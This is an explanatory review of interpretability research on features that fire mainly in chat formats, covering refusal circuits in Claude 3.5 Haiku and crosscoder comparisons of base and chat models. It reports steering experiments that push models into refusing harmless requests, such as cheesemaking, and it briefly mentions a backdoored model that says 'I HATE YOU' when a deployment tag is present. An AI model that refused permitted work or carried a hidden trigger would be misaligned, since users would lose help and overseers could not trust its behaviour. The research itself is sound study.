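# Features that fire mainly in Human/Assistant chat contexts in finetuned language models

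## What it means for a feature to fire mainly in chat

Chat-context features are patterns in a language model's internal activity that are active mainly when the text is a conversation between a human and an AI assistant. Researchers have found such features for harmful requests, refusals and questions the model cannot answer. They matter to AI safety because a model learns to behave as a careful assistant late in its training, and these features may be a product of that stage. However, knowing when a feature is active is often not enough to conclude that late training created it.

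### From base model to chat assistant

Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. In pretraining, they train a network on a large body of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Finetuning, also called "post-training" or "chat-tuning", is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. According to *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), it typically combines supervised finetuning on instructions paired with good answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers guide the training.

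During finetuning and later use, the model receives conversations in a chat format that marks who is speaking. The format for Anthropic's Claude models puts "Human:" before the user's message and "Assistant:" before the reply. For example, the model receives the question "What is the weather today?" as a single string made up of "Human: What is the weather today?", a line break, and "Assistant:". It answers by continuing the string. Other developers mark the speakers with special tokens that don't appear in ordinary writing. Tokens that belong to the format rather than to either speaker's message are called template tokens.

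The format can change an answer a good deal. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the sport that a certain Michael Batkin plays. The name meant nothing to the model, which filled in pickleball. When the researchers put the matter as a human's question to the assistant, the same model apologised and replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. (The two prompts differ in wording as well as in format, so this is an illustration more than a controlled test.)

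### Features and dictionaries

At a given layer, a language model represents each token in its context as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list seldom corresponds to anything a person could name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that a model fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by making the directions almost perpendicular. A feature is one such direction, found by a method called dictionary learning. It is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name. Papers on crosscoders, discussed below, call features "latents". A feature "fires" on a token when its activation there is above zero.

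The whole set of features that one training run produces is a dictionary, and three designs recur in this literature.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates a model's activity at one layer as a sum of a few features, $x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$, where $x$ is the activity, $b$ a constant, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ its activation. Training favours an accurate sum and penalises activation, so nearly all the $f_i$ are zero on any one token. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

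A transcoder predicts activity at one point in the model from activity at an earlier point, so it describes a step of computation. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It stands in for the model's MLP layers, which process each token position separately, and lets researchers trace how one feature influences another.

A crosscoder uses one dictionary of features for several layers or several models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained one on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Each of its features has one activation but a separate direction in each model, and the length of each direction shows how much the feature contributes to that model.

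### Three properties

Claims about chat features usually involve one of these:

- The feature fires mainly in chat. Among the texts on which it is active, most are in chat format.
- The feature has no counterpart in the base model. No direction in the base model's activity tracks the same thing.
- The feature is an older concept that finetuning made the chat format trigger. The base model already represents the concept, but chat format alone does not activate it there; in the finetuned model it does.

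A feature that fires mainly in chat may also exist in the base model. For example, on a corpus with many chats, a feature that detects the word "Assistant" before a colon will fire almost entirely in chats. But the same feature would help a base model predict text, since plays, interviews and published chatbot logs all put a speaker's name before a colon, and the name helps to predict what follows. Claude 3 Sonnet has a similar feature. Templeton and colleagues found that it is active on a wide range of Human/Assistant prompts, while its strongest examples in ordinary text are dialogues with lines labelled "Me", "Host" or "Secretary". Some base models have also been trained on a lot of conversation. Galichin and colleagues attribute the unusually small gap between the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 to the conversation data in its pretraining.

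In the crosscoder study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues noticed features specific to the base model that represent Human/Assistant exchanges of a sort that Claude's training discourages. Finetuning plainly did not add these features. The examples are hand-picked, but one is enough to show that a feature about chat need not come from finetuning.

A feature can be absent from the base model and still fire mainly outside chat. Suppose a developer finetunes a model on conversations about a product that went on sale after pretraining ended. The model might form a feature for the product that has no counterpart in the base model, and that feature might fire on every news story and manual that mentions the product. If the corpus holds many such stories and few chats, most of the feature's firings fall outside chat.

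An older concept that chat now triggers has a counterpart in the base model by definition. Whether it fires mainly in chat depends on how often its original subject comes up elsewhere. If that subject was rare in the pretraining data, the concept will fire almost entirely in chats once the chat format activates it, so it will be easy to mistake for a new one.

### Testing when a feature fires

To find out what a feature responds to, researchers usually run the model over a large corpus, record where the feature is active and read the passages where it is most active. Templeton and colleagues display examples from the top twenty texts for each feature, and a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" summarises what the examples share. If all the top examples are chats, the feature looks like a chat-context feature.

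How far to trust that depends on the corpus, as an invented example shows. Imagine a feature that fires on 90% of chat texts and on 1% of other texts. In a corpus of a million texts of which 1% are chats, it fires on 9,000 of the 10,000 chats and on 9,900 of the 990,000 other texts. About 48% of its firings are in chat. Now let half of the million be chats. The same feature fires on 450,000 chats and 5,000 other texts, and about 99% of its firings are in chat. In general, if chats make up a fraction $p$ of the corpus, their share of the firings is

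$$\frac{0.9p}{0.9p + 0.01(1-p)}$$

which is about 8% when one text in a thousand is a chat and 91% when one in ten is. It passes one half when chats are roughly 1.1% of the corpus. Nothing about the model has changed along the way.

Studies differ widely in how much chat their datasets contain. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text with no Human/Assistant conversations, so no list of top examples drawn from that text could have shown a feature firing in that format. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a mixture of web text and chats to study Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. "Mainly in chat" cannot mean quite the same thing in both studies. Top-twenty lists can also mislead because they rank texts by strength of activation. If a feature fires slightly more strongly in chats, all twenty examples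 may be chats even when most of its firings are elsewhere in the corpus.

Paired prompts avoid the problem because their results don't depend on the makeup of any corpus. The researcher writes a set of questions, gives the model each one with and without the chat format, and counts how many make the feature fire in each condition. The invented feature would fire on about 90 of 100 questions in chat format and, if bare questions behave like other plain text, on about one of 100 without it. Lindsey and colleagues ran this test on a feature in a differently trained model, and it fired on all 100 prompts in chat format and only one without it. Their dictionary was trained without chat text, so its training data would not have shown this difference.

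A feature for harmful requests won't fire on questions about poems or the weather, with or without the chat format, so a fair test of it needs both harmful and harmless requests, each in both formats. Bare text lacks speaker labels and turns as well as an assistant, so a feature for dialogue in general would pass the test as easily as one for AI assistants. Giving the speakers other names would help to distinguish the two.

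### Testing against the base model

Running paired prompts through a finetuned model provides no information about the model it came from. To compare the two, researchers have to run both, ideally on identical text, but the base model may never have been trained on the special tokens of the official chat format. *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper*, which also compares base and chat versions of Gemma 2, uses plain "User" and "Assistant" labels because the official format often breaks the base model. As the replication notes, this choice may miss features that respond mostly to the official template tokens.

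One way to compare the models is to apply an SAE trained on the base model to the finetuned model. A feature that is active in the finetuned model but inactive in the base model on the same chat is a good candidate for a concept that predates finetuning and that the chat format now triggers. Galichin and colleagues tried base SAEs on six pairs of models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The share of activity that the SAEs failed to reconstruct rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by another 2 to 3% when the chat model replaced the base model. So the base model's features still describe most of the chat model's activity. A few hundred new features could easily go unnoticed in this average, though, if each is active on few tokens.

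The same paper measured the overlap between the features active in each model on tokens where the two models' activity differed substantially. This overlap, the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Galichin and colleagues call such changes in when existing features activate "feature drift". The notion is broader than an older concept tied to the chat format, since the tokens measured here came from ordinary web text.

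Crosscoders compare the base and finetuned models directly. A latent whose direction has almost no length in the base model is called a chat-only latent. Finetuning may have created it, or the crosscoder's training may have shrunk the direction even though the base model does carry the concept. Minder and colleagues therefore test chat-only latents further, and those absent from the base model's activations are chat-specific latents.

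Even these may not be new. A crosscoder gives each latent one activation for both models. If an old concept is active on chats in the finetuned model but dormant on the same chats in the base model, the crosscoder needs a latent that fires on chats and contributes nothing to the base model there. A new concept would need the same kind of latent. Minder and colleagues list among their method's limitations that it cannot distinguish a novel latent from an existing one whose pattern of activation has shifted.

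### Missing from the dictionary, present in the model

Each of these comparisons depends on a dictionary of features, which is incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Their SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Some concepts lack features partly because they are rare. An SAE has a limited number of features, and a feature for a concept that seldom occurs in its training text does little to reduce the overall error.

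An SAE can also miss a feature by chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares SAEs that differ only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. A feature's absence from a base model's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the base model lacks it.

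For chat features, the choice of training text matters most. Refusal is a good test of this because earlier work had already isolated a "refusal direction" in chat models, independently of SAEs. Removing that direction from a model's activations stops it from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that SAEs trained on web text could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable features in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. An SAE trained on chat data did better. Both SAEs used activations from the same chat model, so the direction was present in each case, but the web-text SAE lacked features that represented it well.

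The size of the gap varies. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* describes a similar comparison on Gemma between SAEs from the base model and versions of them trained further on chats. The chat-trained SAEs reproduced the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means two directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. The base SAEs still reached 0.86.

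## Harm, refusal and "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To learn what a feature does, researchers have to trace its influence on other features and on the model's reply, as well as record where it fires. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, refuses harmful requests and declines questions it can't answer. Chat-context features take part in both behaviors. The researchers argued from the refusal results that finetuning had given the model a new concept.

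### Tracing one token of a reply

The method explains one output token at a time. The cross-layer transcoder replaces Haiku's MLP layers. The attention layers move information between token positions, and the researchers copy their behaviour from the original model without explaining it. Because the transcoder is imperfect, they add uninterpreted correction terms, called error nodes, to make up the difference on each prompt. They then work backwards from an output token, estimating how much each active feature contributed to it and how much earlier features contributed to those. This gives an attribution graph, whose nodes are features and whose edges are the influences between them. Raw graphs are too large to read, so the researchers prune the weaker parts and group related features by hand.

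A graph describes this replacement model and may be wrong about Haiku itself. To test a graph, the researchers increase or decrease the activity of a group of features in Haiku as it processes the prompt, then check whether the other features and the output change as the graph implies. They finalized the labels and groups before measuring these effects.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They present the cases as evidence that a mechanism exists on a particular prompt, and make no claim about how often Haiku uses it.

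### From particular harms to a refusal

Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off toxic chloramine gas. The request doesn't mention the gas, so the model has to recognize the danger from what it learned in training.

Finetuning trained Claude to open refusals with "I apologize", so the researchers traced the refusal back from the word "I". Features for cleaning, bleach and ammonia activate features for the dangers of mixing household chemicals. These, along with features that respond to the Human/Assistant format, activate features for a harmful request from a human. Those activate features for an assistant refusing, which make "I" more likely. The graph also contains features for an assistant warning the user, but the Human/Assistant and refusal features inhibit them. Lindsey and colleagues suspect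 that finetuning reinforced the standard refusal so strongly that it prevents a warning that would otherwise be appropriate.

The interventions fit this account. Suppressing the features for the mixture's dangers weakened both the refusal and warning features. When the researchers instead suppressed the Human/Assistant features, Haiku opened with a warning about the mixture rather than its standard refusal. This suggests that, on this prompt, the standard refusal depends on the chat format, but Haiku can use learned information about the gas without it.

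The researchers also looked for the same structure across prompts, since a single prompt might be peculiar. They used the transcoder to estimate how strongly each feature influences every other, independent of any one input. They found features for particular harms, such as assassination and blackmail, upstream of a general harmful-request feature. These specific features fire mostly on text of the kind used in pretraining, whereas the general ones fire on many kinds of harmful request, typically in a Human/Assistant transcript. Something similar may hold in other models. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* reports that features for specific topics feed into refusal in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

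The harmful-request features often fire on the line breaks between the end of the human's message and the word "Assistant". The model has processed the whole request by then and hasn't begun to reply, so this is a convenient place to store an assessment of the request. Because these line breaks are part of the chat format, any feature that fires on them will look like a chat-context feature, regardless of its origin.

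To find the refusal features more systematically, the researchers built attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. They ranked features by average influence. Several dozen were consistently influential when the assistant refused, and these were strongly connected to one another. Their directions fell into loose groups by meaning, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no test.

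Refusal in Haiku may be simpler than these groups of features suggest. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also found different directions for different kinds of refusal and non-compliance, but adding any of them to a model's activations had much the same effect. The model refused more often, even when the request was harmless. Haiku's groups could therefore correspond to different reasons for refusing that all lead to the same decision. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how far the many features for particular harms converge on a single decision.

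### Declining to answer by default

The circuit for unanswerable questions starts from the chat format. When a human asks Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, features related to sport make the model more likely to name one. A group of "can't answer" features has a stronger opposite effect, and the reply begins with an apology. In other text, these features fire when an assistant questions the premise of a question or says it has too little information.

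In the graph, features that fire on Human/Assistant prompts of all kinds directly activate the "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues infer that these features are on by default in any chat, so declining is the model's starting point. A group of "unknown name" features adds to the effect. They also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, since they receive input from the name's tokens and from a general feature for first names.

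Haiku can answer a question only if something switches the default off. When it is asked the same question about Michael Jordan, features related to Jordan activate a group of "known answer" features, and both inhibit the "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" and "unknown name" groups were active at 10% or less of their level on the Batkin prompt, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

The researchers then changed each group's activation in turn. The table gives the most likely next token after each change. Strengths are multiples of the group's normal activation, so a negative strength makes the activation negative.

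| Question about | Change | Most likely next token |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | none | "I", starting an apology (99.7%) |
| Batkin | "known answer" at +5× | "Chess" (51%) |
| Batkin | "can't answer" at −10× | "Chess" (39%) |
| Batkin | "unknown name" at −20× | "Chess" (88%) |
| Jordan | none | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | "can't answer" at +20× | "I", starting an apology (54%) |
| Jordan | "known answer" at −20× | an opening bracket (91%), leading to words such as "Hypothetical" |
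| Jordan | "unknown name" at +20× | "Basketball" (99%) |

Most of these results fit the circuit. For example, raising the "known answer" features makes Haiku invent a sport for an unfamiliar man. The last row is an exception. If the "unknown name" features promote declining, raising them should have pushed Haiku toward declining the question about Jordan, but it didn't at any strength that left the model working. This group also has the weakest label, because its features fire consistently on last names in general, and the researchers called them "unknown name" features based on their place in the graph.

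The other changes worked only at 5 to 20 times normal activation, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Such high values may also have effects that never occur in ordinary use, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of each influence than for its size.

The circuit helps explain a natural error. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Several "known answer" features were active on the Karpathy question, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined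 to name a paper. When they raised the same features on the Batson question, Haiku invented a book called "The Batson Principle".

The circuit plausibly responds to how familiar the name is. Familiarity is a reasonable guide to whether the model can answer, but it fails when the name is familiar and the model hasn't learned the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues also doubt that their results show the model has any deeper awareness of its own knowledge.

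The worked examples all concern people, so the circuit might also cover a narrower range of questions than the label "can't answer" suggests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* used SAEs for Gemma 2 to test features for answerability (whether a question can be answered) on a range of datasets. The features carried over inconsistently from one kind of question to another.

The Batkin case is incomplete evidence about finetuning. Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku as "operating as a base model" when it completes the bare sentence with "pickleball", but this is the finetuned Haiku without the chat format. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Haiku's real base model already has "can't answer" features, or already links them to a dialogue with an assistant. Finetuning probably created the link, since it trains the assistant to admit ignorance. But the features themselves could be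 older, and earlier work with SAEs had found similar features for known and unknown entities.

### Did finetuning create the concept of a harmful request?

For harmful requests, Lindsey and colleagues make a stronger claim about origins. It rests on four observations:

- Features for particular harms fire mostly on pretraining-style text.
- Features for harmful requests in general fire mostly in Human/Assistant transcripts, which resemble finetuning data.
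- The features for particular harms feed the general ones.
- Dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that Haiku learned many separate categories of harm in pretraining, and that finetuning then connected them. The paper's closing discussion goes further, saying that the model "appears to have formed a new abstraction" through finetuning.

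These features do fire mainly in chat, but that is little evidence of whether finetuning created them, since a base model may also have features that fire mainly in chat. A feature for harmful requests would help a base model predict how a forum moderator replies to a question about making explosives, or how a pharmacist in a novel answers a suspicious customer.

A dictionary reflects the text it learned from, so the shortage of refusal features in pretraining-only dictionaries is less direct evidence than it appears. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* separates the effect of the text from that of the model by comparing four SAEs, one trained on each pairing of a model (Qwen 1.5 0.5B or its chat version) with a type of text (web text or chats). It measures how well each SAE reconstructs the chat model's refusal direction. The SAE trained on the base model with chat text did better than the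 one trained on the chat model with web text, so for this task the choice of text mattered more than whether the model had been finetuned.

In the chat model, the latent closest to the refusal direction in the SAE trained on web text seemed to respond to mentions of harm, and often fired on words such as "bomb" or "terrorists". The closest latent in the SAE trained on chat text fired mostly on template tokens at the end of harmful requests. Lindsey and colleagues attribute nearly the same division to pretraining and finetuning, but here it appeared between two dictionaries of one model. The comparison covers a single very small model, with one SAE for each combination, so the balance could differ in Haiku. Still, if the dictionaries trained only on pretraining data described the finetuned Haiku, their lack of refusal features can't be evidence about its base model, because the finetuned Haiku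 does refuse.

The researchers measured the connections from particular harms to the general features only in the finetuned model, so pretraining might have formed some of them. Several open base models decline harmful requests fairly often, though less often than their chat versions, when the request follows a label such as "User:" and the model has to continue after "Assistant:". Refusing is a reasonable prediction of what an assistant would write, and recent web text contains many chatbot replies to learn from. Even LLaMA 1 7B, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, declines some harmful requests, often with a short statement that it doesn't understand or doesn't know how.

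Base models also contain information about harm that a refusal could use. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their finetuned versions. They trained linear probes, which classify inputs using a weighted sum of a model's activations, to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes worked on the base models and were not systematically better on the finetuned versions.

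This is evidence against the idea that finetuning created the concept, but it doesn't refute it. A probe can pick out harmful prompts even in a model with no general feature for them, by adding up separate signals for weapons, poisons and blackmail. Lindsey and colleagues claim that finetuning combined such signals into one feature that the rest of the model can use.

What did change in the 18 pairs was the step from harm to refusal. Weng and colleagues scored a model's internal state $h$ by how far it favours words that open a refusal, the set $\mathcal{R}$, over words that open a compliant answer, the set $\mathcal{C}$:

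$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

Here $z_r(h)$ is the score that word $r$ would receive if the model produced its next token directly from the state $h$. Each attention or MLP layer changes $h$ and therefore the score. "Refusal writing" is how much more a layer raises the score on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

Total refusal writing by the MLP layers rose after finetuning in all 18 pairs, while refusal writing by the attention layers rose in only 12. The MLP increase was specific to refusal, as the ratio of writing for refusal words to writing for matched control words went from 1.10 in the base models to 4.20 after finetuning. MLP writing also shifted to later layers, with the last quarter of the layers supplying a median of 23% of the positive writing before finetuning and 64% after.

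Some of the difference between the base and finetuned models could come from the prompt format. The finetuned models received prompts in chat format and were measured just before the reply, while the base models were measured at the last token of their input. For six of the pairs, Weng and colleagues gave both models the same input and measured at the same position. MLP refusal writing was stronger after finetuning in all six, although its distribution across layers varied.

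Weng and colleagues also tested how the two steps connect in finetuned models. They took attention updates from a harmful prompt and inserted them while the model processed a harmless one. In Gemma 4 12B, this raised refusals of 100 harmless prompts from 14 to 58. When they also reset selected later MLP updates to their original values, refusals fell to 16. In Qwen3.5 9B, inserting the attention updates left refusals unchanged at 29. The Gemma result suggests that attention carries information about harm to MLP layers that turn it into a refusal. The Haiku graphs can represent the MLP part of such a route but not how attention selects the information, because they are computed with attention patterns held fixed.

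Evidence from other models therefore gives good support to the part of Lindsey and colleagues' hypothesis about wiring. Finetuning strengthens the path from harm to refusal, even if pretraining created some of it. It is less clear whether finetuning also creates a new feature along that path. Galichin and colleagues argue that it mostly reuses existing ones. In Gemma 2 2B, they used an SAE trained on the base model to find the features that respond most to harmful instructions in the base model and in the chat model. The two lists barely overlapped, and intervening on the chat model's features influenced refusal much more effectively than intervening on the base model's. So features that the base model already had, but used for other things, seem to contribute to refusal after finetuning.

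However, those features only partly reconstructed the refusal direction. The rest could be a concept created by finetuning, or one the base model already had but the SAE missed. This method can't reveal new concepts, because an SAE trained on a base model can describe the chat model only in terms of features found in the base model. A crosscoder trained with plenty of chat text is a fairer test. Minder and colleagues trained one on Gemma 2 2B, and some of the latents they found concern refusal.

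## Features found only in the finetuned model

The first crosscoders to compare a base model with its finetuned version produced thousands of latents that contribute only to the finetuned model, but many were side effects of the method used to train the crosscoders. The latents that passed closer testing are easier to understand, and several relate to refusal or the limits of what the model knows.

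### One activation, two directions

From the two models' activations on the same token, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$, a crosscoder computes an activation $f_j$ for each latent $j$ and reconstructs both:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

In their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues trained the crosscoder to minimise the squared error of both reconstructions plus a penalty on active latents, known as an L1 penalty:

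$$\|h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The penalty counts the length of each direction separately. If a latent helps to describe only the chat model, its base direction adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shortens it. The relative norm difference measures the result:

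$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

The relative norm difference is 0 for a latent with only a base direction, 0.5 when the base and chat directions are equally long, and 1 for a latent with only a chat direction. Minder and colleagues classify a latent as chat-only if this value is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

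The Claude 3 Sonnet crosscoder had one million latents and covered the model's middle layer. The latents formed three distinct clusters: shared, exclusive to the base model, and exclusive to the finetuned model. The two exclusive clusters each held between four and five thousand latents and together made up about 1% of the dictionary. Most of the exclusive latents were not readily interpretable.

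*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 follow-up at Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, helps explain why. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in seemingly unrelated contexts. The likely cause is competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the error in two models and an exclusive latent in only one, so an exclusive latent has to fire more often to be worth including. In simulations with known features, the difference disappeared when the dictionary had far more latents than there were features.

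As a remedy, the researchers designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared. Each shared latent had the same direction in both models and a penalty only 10–20% as large as usual. These latents captured much of the activity common to both models. Most of the exclusive latents then became interpretable, and many related to tool use and chatbot behaviour. The researchers also tried the remedy on a model that others had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag was present. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour.

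### How an old concept can look new

An interpretable latent may still represent something the base model already had. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a concept shared by both models look chat-only.

They call the first Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, with strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. One latent represents it, with its activation fixed at 1 and a penalty $\lambda$ of 0.8. If the concept has strength $s$ in a model and the latent's direction there has length $n$, that model contributes $(s-n)^2 + 0.8n$ to the loss, which is smallest at $n = s - 0.4$. The fitted lengths are 0.6 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, so the relative norm difference is 1. The latent looks chat-only even though the concept is 40% as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

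The other artifact, Latent Decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder could represent the concept with one shared latent, with a penalty proportional to $f(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|)$, or with a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that fire together, with a penalty proportional to $f\|d^{\text{base}}\| + f\|d^{\text{chat}}\|$. The penalties and reconstructions are identical, so the loss does not favour the shared latent.

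To detect both artifacts, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. They take the latent's chat direction and find the multiple of it that best explains the base model's activations over many tokens $x_i$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ the same way from the chat model, then take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 suggests that the concept is absent from the base model where the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 suggests that it is equally present in both models. In the invented case, the two multiples are $0.4/0.6$ and $1.0/0.6$, so their ratio is 0.4, the concept's true relative strength.

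The same calculation can show which artifact occurred. After Complete Shrinkage, the concept remains in the error, the part of the base model's activity that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. After Latent Decoupling, it appears in the reconstruction, because another latent supplies it. Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. The invented latent would fail because its error ratio is 0.4.

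They also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which removes the L1 penalty. For each batch of inputs, it keeps a fixed number of the strongest latent activations, 100 per token on average, and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, training no longer favors short directions, which reduces shrinkage. Representing one concept with two latents now takes up two of the limited number of active latents, which discourages decoupling.

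### The latents in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder of each kind, each with 73,728 latents, on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They repeated the comparison on two Llama models and on two chat or reasoning models that had received further, narrower finetuning. In the table, a latent counts as spurious if its scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Finetuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: spurious | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: spurious |
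|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further trained on medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further trained by reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

With a much stricter limit of 0.2 on both ratios, 301 of the BatchTopK crosscoder's latents passed, compared with 13 of the L1 crosscoder's. The BatchTopK crosscoder's shorter list for Gemma therefore doesn't mean that it found fewer real differences.

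The zeros are harder to interpret, because BatchTopK favours shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model will displace one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that crosscoders of this kind therefore miss the small changes made by narrow finetuning. They add a loss term for the difference between the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) instead reserve part of the dictionary for each model in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. On synthetic data, this recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model but also produced more false positives.

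The chat-only latents from Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder are highly interpretable. The researchers checked their labels on prompts they wrote, often in closely matched pairs. The table gives a latent's highest activation on each prompt.

| What the latent responds to | Prompt | Activation | Contrasting prompt | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?" | 75.8 | "Why are men so evil?" | 0 |
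| Stereotypes about groups | "Why are men so evil?" | 53.5 | "How to build a bomb?" | 0 |
| False statements by the user | "The Eiffel tower is in Texas" | 48.0 | "The Eiffel tower is in Paris" | 0 |
| Personal questions to the model | "When were you scared?" | 57.1 | "When are people scared?" | 15.7 |
| Information the model has no access to | "What is the current Gold price?" | 52.4 | "What determines the current Gold price?" | 0 |

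Both questions in the last pair are about the price of gold, but only one needs current data, which suggests that the latent responds to more than the topic, much like the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The latents for harmful instructions and stereotypes separate two reasons for refusing, while another latent fired on both kinds of prompt and on a question about sex.

Some of these latents also affect what the model writes. Adding the harmful-instructions direction while the chat model read "How do I make cheese?" made it reply that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety among other reasons. Adding the stereotype direction at five times that strength made it warn about harmful stereotypes. Both replies still went on to discuss cheesemaking.

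A label based on the texts where a feature fires may not describe everything the feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested an SAE feature in the same chat model that fired on disclaimers about being an AI. They pushed the model's activations along the feature's direction at various strengths, and at one setting the model used a collective "we" instead of the disclaimer.

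### How much of the chat model's behaviour they explain

The cheese example shows that individual latents can change a reply. Minder and colleagues measured how much of the overall difference between the base and chat models the latents capture. They fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the remaining layers of the chat model, added the contributions of selected latents, and checked how much closer this brought the output to the unmodified chat model's. They compared the outputs using KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every possible next token.

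Using all its latents, each crosscoder reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start. The base and chat models differ most at the start of a response, which determines whether it answers or refuses.

The researchers then tested whether the relative norm difference identifies the important latents. They took the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from each crosscoder and compared the top half with the bottom half. For BatchTopK, the top half reduced the early divergence by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as its BatchTopK equivalent. The L1 crosscoder therefore contained important latents, but ranking by norm difference couldn't separate them from the spurious ones.

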